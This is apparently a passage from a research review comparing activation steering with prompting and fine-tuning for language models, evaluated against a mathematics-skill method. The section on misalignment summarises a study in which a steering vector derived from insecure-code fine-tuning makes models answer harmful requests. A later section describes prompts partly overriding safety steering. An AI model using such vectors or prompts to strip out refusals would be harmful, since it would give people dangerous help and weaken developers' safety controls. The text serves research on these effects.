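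| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PCA | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 | – |

Neither LoRA nor SFT had a higher overall gain than prompting. In the smaller model, both made the concept more prominent but addressed the request less well. In the larger one, both did worse than prompting on concept expression and relevance. The SFT results are less certain because they cover only 13 and 15 concepts.

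These results are weak evidence about fine-tuning for mathematics. A model tuned to follow instructions can already mention a concept when asked, so an instruction is enough. But it may be unable to solve a hard problem whatever the prompt, and training on thousands of solutions can help where a prompt can't. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the calculus half also helped more than steering towards it.

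In the other languages, most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but more of them reduced relevance and fluency. With difference of means in the smaller model, for example, the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61. In the larger model, three methods kept more of their gain than prompting did. A-PSR was ahead by only one percentage point. A linear probe kept 123% of its gain and a form of PCA on differences kept 102%, but their gains in English were small, at 0.21 and 0.11.

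The results also depend on the amount of training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, the overall gain in Gemma-2-9B was 0.91 for A-PSR, 0.32 for SFT, 0.21 for difference of means and 0.09 for LoRA. Prompting gained 1.06 without any training examples.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Tan and co-authors pointed out in 2024 how much a steering vector's effect varies between inputs, and SteerScope measures a related variation between sets of examples. Yang and colleagues drew five different sets of 24 examples and computed the standard deviation of the gain for each concept. In Gemma-2-2B, difference of means had an average gain of 0.027 and an average standard deviation of 0.039, so the choice of examples made more difference than the steering. A-PSR's gain of 0.63 was much larger than its standard deviation of 0.12.

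One could test AutoSkill the same way by deriving its directions from several random halves of the 50,000 traces and steering with the directions from each half. With so many traces, the first few directions would probably change very little, but later ones, including the eighth, which gave the best training set, might change more.

A language model, the same one that AxBench uses, gives all the scores for concept, relevance and fluency. Wu and colleagues compared its grades with those of five people. Its grades correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's grades correlated with one another at 0.57. The model therefore grades about as well as a person, but people agree only moderately, so a small difference between two methods may mean little.

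### Steering only the first tokens

The methods in SteerScope mostly steer throughout the answer, which may cause some of their side effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) instead steer at the last token of the prompt and then stop, or continue for only a few tokens. A prompt is also given only at the start, and its effect lasts because the model attends to the prompt and to the text it has already written.

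They show mathematically that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a new token to the prompt. The result holds for one head with the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. A related result estimates how strong a short intervention has to be. To replace a push of strength λ at several tokens by a single push at token j, the strength should be about

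β = λ · (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / aⱼ

where a₁ to aₙ measure how much attention each of the n steered tokens gets. If five tokens get equal attention, one of them needs five times the strength. This gives the closest match to the attention output, which isn't necessarily the best strength for controlling behaviour.

Zhu and Zhu compared steering one or five tokens with steering continuously, using four Qwen and OLMo models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The target behaviours were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box or in plain text. They used accuracy on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 to measure how much capability the models lost. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave and preserved more accuracy.

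Whether steering outperformed prompting depended on the target behaviour. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was better for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to counter that tendency. If so, steering may be most useful where a model tends to disregard instructions.

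The format results also show that steering only at the start can affect what the model writes at the end of a long solution, so short steering would be a natural variant to try with AutoSkill. If steering towards calculus for only the first few tokens gave the same gain on MATH-500, the vector would probably be setting the model's initial approach instead of helping with each step. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't test this, because they chose the vectors' targets in advance and, on mathematics, measured only format and loss of accuracy.

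### Misalignment from a narrow vector

Betley and co-authors reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) find that a steering vector can produce a similar effect. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference in their activations to get a steering vector. They then added this vector to the original model at a few layers while it read the prompt and, in the main experiment, while it wrote the first three tokens of its response.

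StrongREJECT, one of the two tests, consists of harmful requests on subjects such as disinformation and illegal goods. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
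| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

On the second test, HEx-PHI, the steered models' rates ranged from 15% to 62%. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not raise it by a comparable amount, so the effect doesn't come from fine-tuning in general.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. But they multiplied the vector by three, so they compared an amplified change with the original change from fine-tuning. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, with other settings, the misalignment rate was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 12.8% at 3. It was zero at a strength of 5, but only because almost none of the answers were coherent.

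Both tests also use direct requests for harmful help, so they mainly measure whether the model has stopped refusing. The term "emergent misalignment" originally referred to broader behaviour, such as expressing harmful views in answer to an innocent question. These rates are good evidence that a vector from a narrow task can reduce refusals in many areas, but weaker evidence that the vector changes the model's values.

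AutoSkill's directions come from harmless mathematics, so they carry less risk than a vector derived from insecure code. However, Kang and colleagues measured only mathematics scores after steering. Running the steered Llama on a set of harmful requests would be an easy additional check.

### Models that recover from steering

Large models can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 requests for explanations and steered each answer towards an unrelated SAE feature. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and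 started again with a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved on theirs less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The result didn't depend on SAE features, since vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%. Only one large model was tested, so it's unclear whether size explains the difference.

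A control experiment suggests that much of the steered model's self-correction comes from reading its own text rather than noticing interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same experiment, so the model can recognise the problem from the text alone. That does not as easily explain why the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering active in both cases, text that followed a natural correction improved about twice as much as text that followed an on-topic opening of the same length.

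When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers that recovered rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Setting 26 SAE features to zero lowered the share to 2.8%. A prompt can therefore partly counteract a steering vector. This is useful against someone who tampers with the activations, but inconvenient for a developer who steers a model for safety.

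At these rates, recovery is too rare to explain why steering does worse than prompting. Recovery is also less likely with AutoSkill, because steering towards calculus during a mathematics problem doesn't take the model off topic. It would also be hard to measure there, since models trained on long solutions often write "wait" and start again without any steering.

### Relevance to AutoSkill

The poor results for PCA in these benchmarks apply to AutoSkill only indirectly. In AxBench, PCA takes the first component of activations from texts that already express a given concept. That component describes how the texts differ, and may have little to do with the concept they share. AutoSkill instead applies PCA to a varied pool of solutions and uses trials to choose among many components. PCA's scores could also have been lowered because the sign of a component is arbitrary. SteerScope tests only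 positive strengths for PCA, so some vectors would have pointed away from the concept unless something else fixed the sign.

The SAE row in AxBench is a closer parallel to AutoSkill, because in both cases a method that used no labels found the directions and a language model described them afterwards. Wu and colleagues steered with each feature and compared the result with a prompt written from that feature's description. The prompts did far better, so prompting is clearly the better option for anyone who wants the described behaviour.

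But this comparison favours the prompt, because the grader checks whether the output matches the description. A feature with a strong, consistent effect would still score low if its description missed that effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are often shallow and partly responsible for the features' poor results. Accuracy on mathematics problems is a better measure in this respect, because it doesn't depend on whether GPT-5 described a direction correctly.

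These benchmarks include mathematics mainly to check whether steering damages performance on it. Han and colleagues' LiveMath experiments are closer to AutoSkill's purpose because they count correct answers. In those experiments, a trained operator did better than the text, though training on the answers may explain the difference. SteerEval has extra targets for reasoning patterns, but the main comparison leaves them out.

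A comparison of AutoSkill's vector with a prompt based on GPT-5's description of the pole should also test the two together. Heyman and Vandeputte got their highest accuracy on format instructions by combining steering with the instruction. If adding the vector raised accuracy above that of the prompt alone, the vector would be contributing something that the description leaves out.
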